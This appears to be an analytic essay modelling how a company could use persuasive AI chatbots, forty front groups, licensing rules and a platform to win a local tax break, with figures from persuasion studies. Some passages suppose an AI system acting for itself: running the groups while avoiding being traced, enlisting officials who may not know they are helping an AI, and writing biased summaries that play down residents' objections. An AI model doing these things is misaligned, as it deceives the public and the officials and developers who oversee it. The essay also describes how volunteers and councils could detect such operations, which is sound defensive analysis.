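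The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed. It had apparently won by making more claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI company may be especially good at this kind of persuasion because it can train its own models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that special training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. Training and prompting mattered more than tailoring messages to each person, which supports Simon and Altay's doubts about AI-driven targeting. But these methods also made the models less accurate.

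When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is a problem for a sponsor that wants lasting support, but not for one that needs people to send letters before a vote in three weeks.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, so the company in the city might do better to find existing supporters than to convert opponents.

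Both kinds of experiment paid people to take part, so they didn't test how hard it is to get people to start a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to anyone who would talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two statements. Chatbots still looked cheaper than ordinary advertising, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100, but they were much harder to use on a large scale.

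At the same response rate, showing the advertisement to all 200,000 adults in the city would produce about 1,770 conversations and cost roughly $6,500. If the people in those conversations responded like the paid participants in the petition experiment, about 350 more would sign the company's petition. If all of them were counted as verified residents, the company's total would rise from 400 to 750, and its share from 12 to 20 per cent.

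This estimate is rough because people who click on an advertisement may differ from paid participants, and more people may be comfortable talking to chatbots now than in 2025. Simon and Altay's evidence also comes mostly from national elections, where many voters have made up their minds. Fewer residents will have a fixed opinion about a local tax break. In the experiment with debaters and canvassers, the AI's advantage over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the subject.

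*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve, partly because most people will still follow little political news. But a council that hears from forty groups supporting a tax break may vote for it even if residents' opinions haven't changed.

### Finding the sponsor

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will help most with producing material and monitoring others, especially for organizations that previously lacked the capacity. The city's volunteers fit that description. Two of them could use AI tools to check fifty groups' filings, websites and letters for shared addresses, directors or wording in an evening.

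Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning groups can fight a malicious swarm with a swarm of their own, because such groups won't impersonate people and outrage spreads more easily than careful argument. That is a good reason to think the independent groups would lose a contest to send more messages. But they don't need to match the company's 40,000 letters if they can show where the letters came from.

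If the council learned that one company controlled all forty groups, it could count them as one, which would cut the company's share of the organizations from 80 to 9 per cent. Some residents who had ignored the project might also start to oppose it, though the Knox County vote is only weak evidence of such a backlash.

Exposure could also hurt the independent groups. A frustrated council might ignore every organization founded in the last two years. This would exclude all forty of the company's groups, but if three of the ten independent groups were also new, the council would ignore them too. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure because the confusion helps them. That makes sense for a sponsor that only wants to delay a decision, but not for a company that needs a tax break from the people it deceived.

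An AI system acting for itself would have no customers or brand to protect, so it might have less to lose than the company if nobody could trace the groups back to it. If its developer did trace them, the system could lose access to the developer's computers, and all forty groups would stop working at once. This is an inference, and it assumes the system relies on those computers.

### With a government or a platform behind it

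State backing would remove the protection that free entry gives independent groups. Suppose the city required a license to campaign and denied licenses to six of the ten independent groups. The company's share of organizations would rise from 80 to 91 per cent. If the council heard only from members of licensed groups, the company's share of verified residents would rise from 12 to 25 per cent. The 1,800 people who had lost their groups could not legally form new ones, so the company would no longer have to worry about an eleventh group.

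The city would still need human officials to enforce the rule, and some might refuse or tell a reporter. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this check could disappear if AI systems took over police work and administration. They also expect protests and public consultations to become less effective if governments depend less on people's cooperation. Both predictions concern a more automated state, so they are weak evidence of what the company could do in an ordinary city today.

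A council could also give the company a less visible form of authority by using its AI system to summarize residents' letters. If the summaries consistently made objections sound minor, the company could reduce objectors' influence without refusing anyone a license. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the related concern that companies supplying persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it. They did not test this. The council could check the summaries by having staff read a random sample of 200 letters and compare what they find with the summaries.

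A large platform would help the company get people to start a conversation, which was a problem for Chen and colleagues. Suppose 120,000 residents use a social network that the company owns, and one in ten agrees to talk to its chatbot. That would produce 12,000 conversations instead of 1,770. At the rate in the petition experiment, about 2,360 more residents would sign. Adding them to the original 400 would give the company 48 per cent of the verified residents, without inventing anyone or paying residents to join.

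An AI system acting for itself would probably have to get such help from officials or a platform's managers, who might not realize they were helping an AI. No known case shows that it could get this help.

The company could also show its opponents' posts to fewer people. This would hurt an eleventh group that has no members to phone much more than the existing ten, which have 3,000 members between them.
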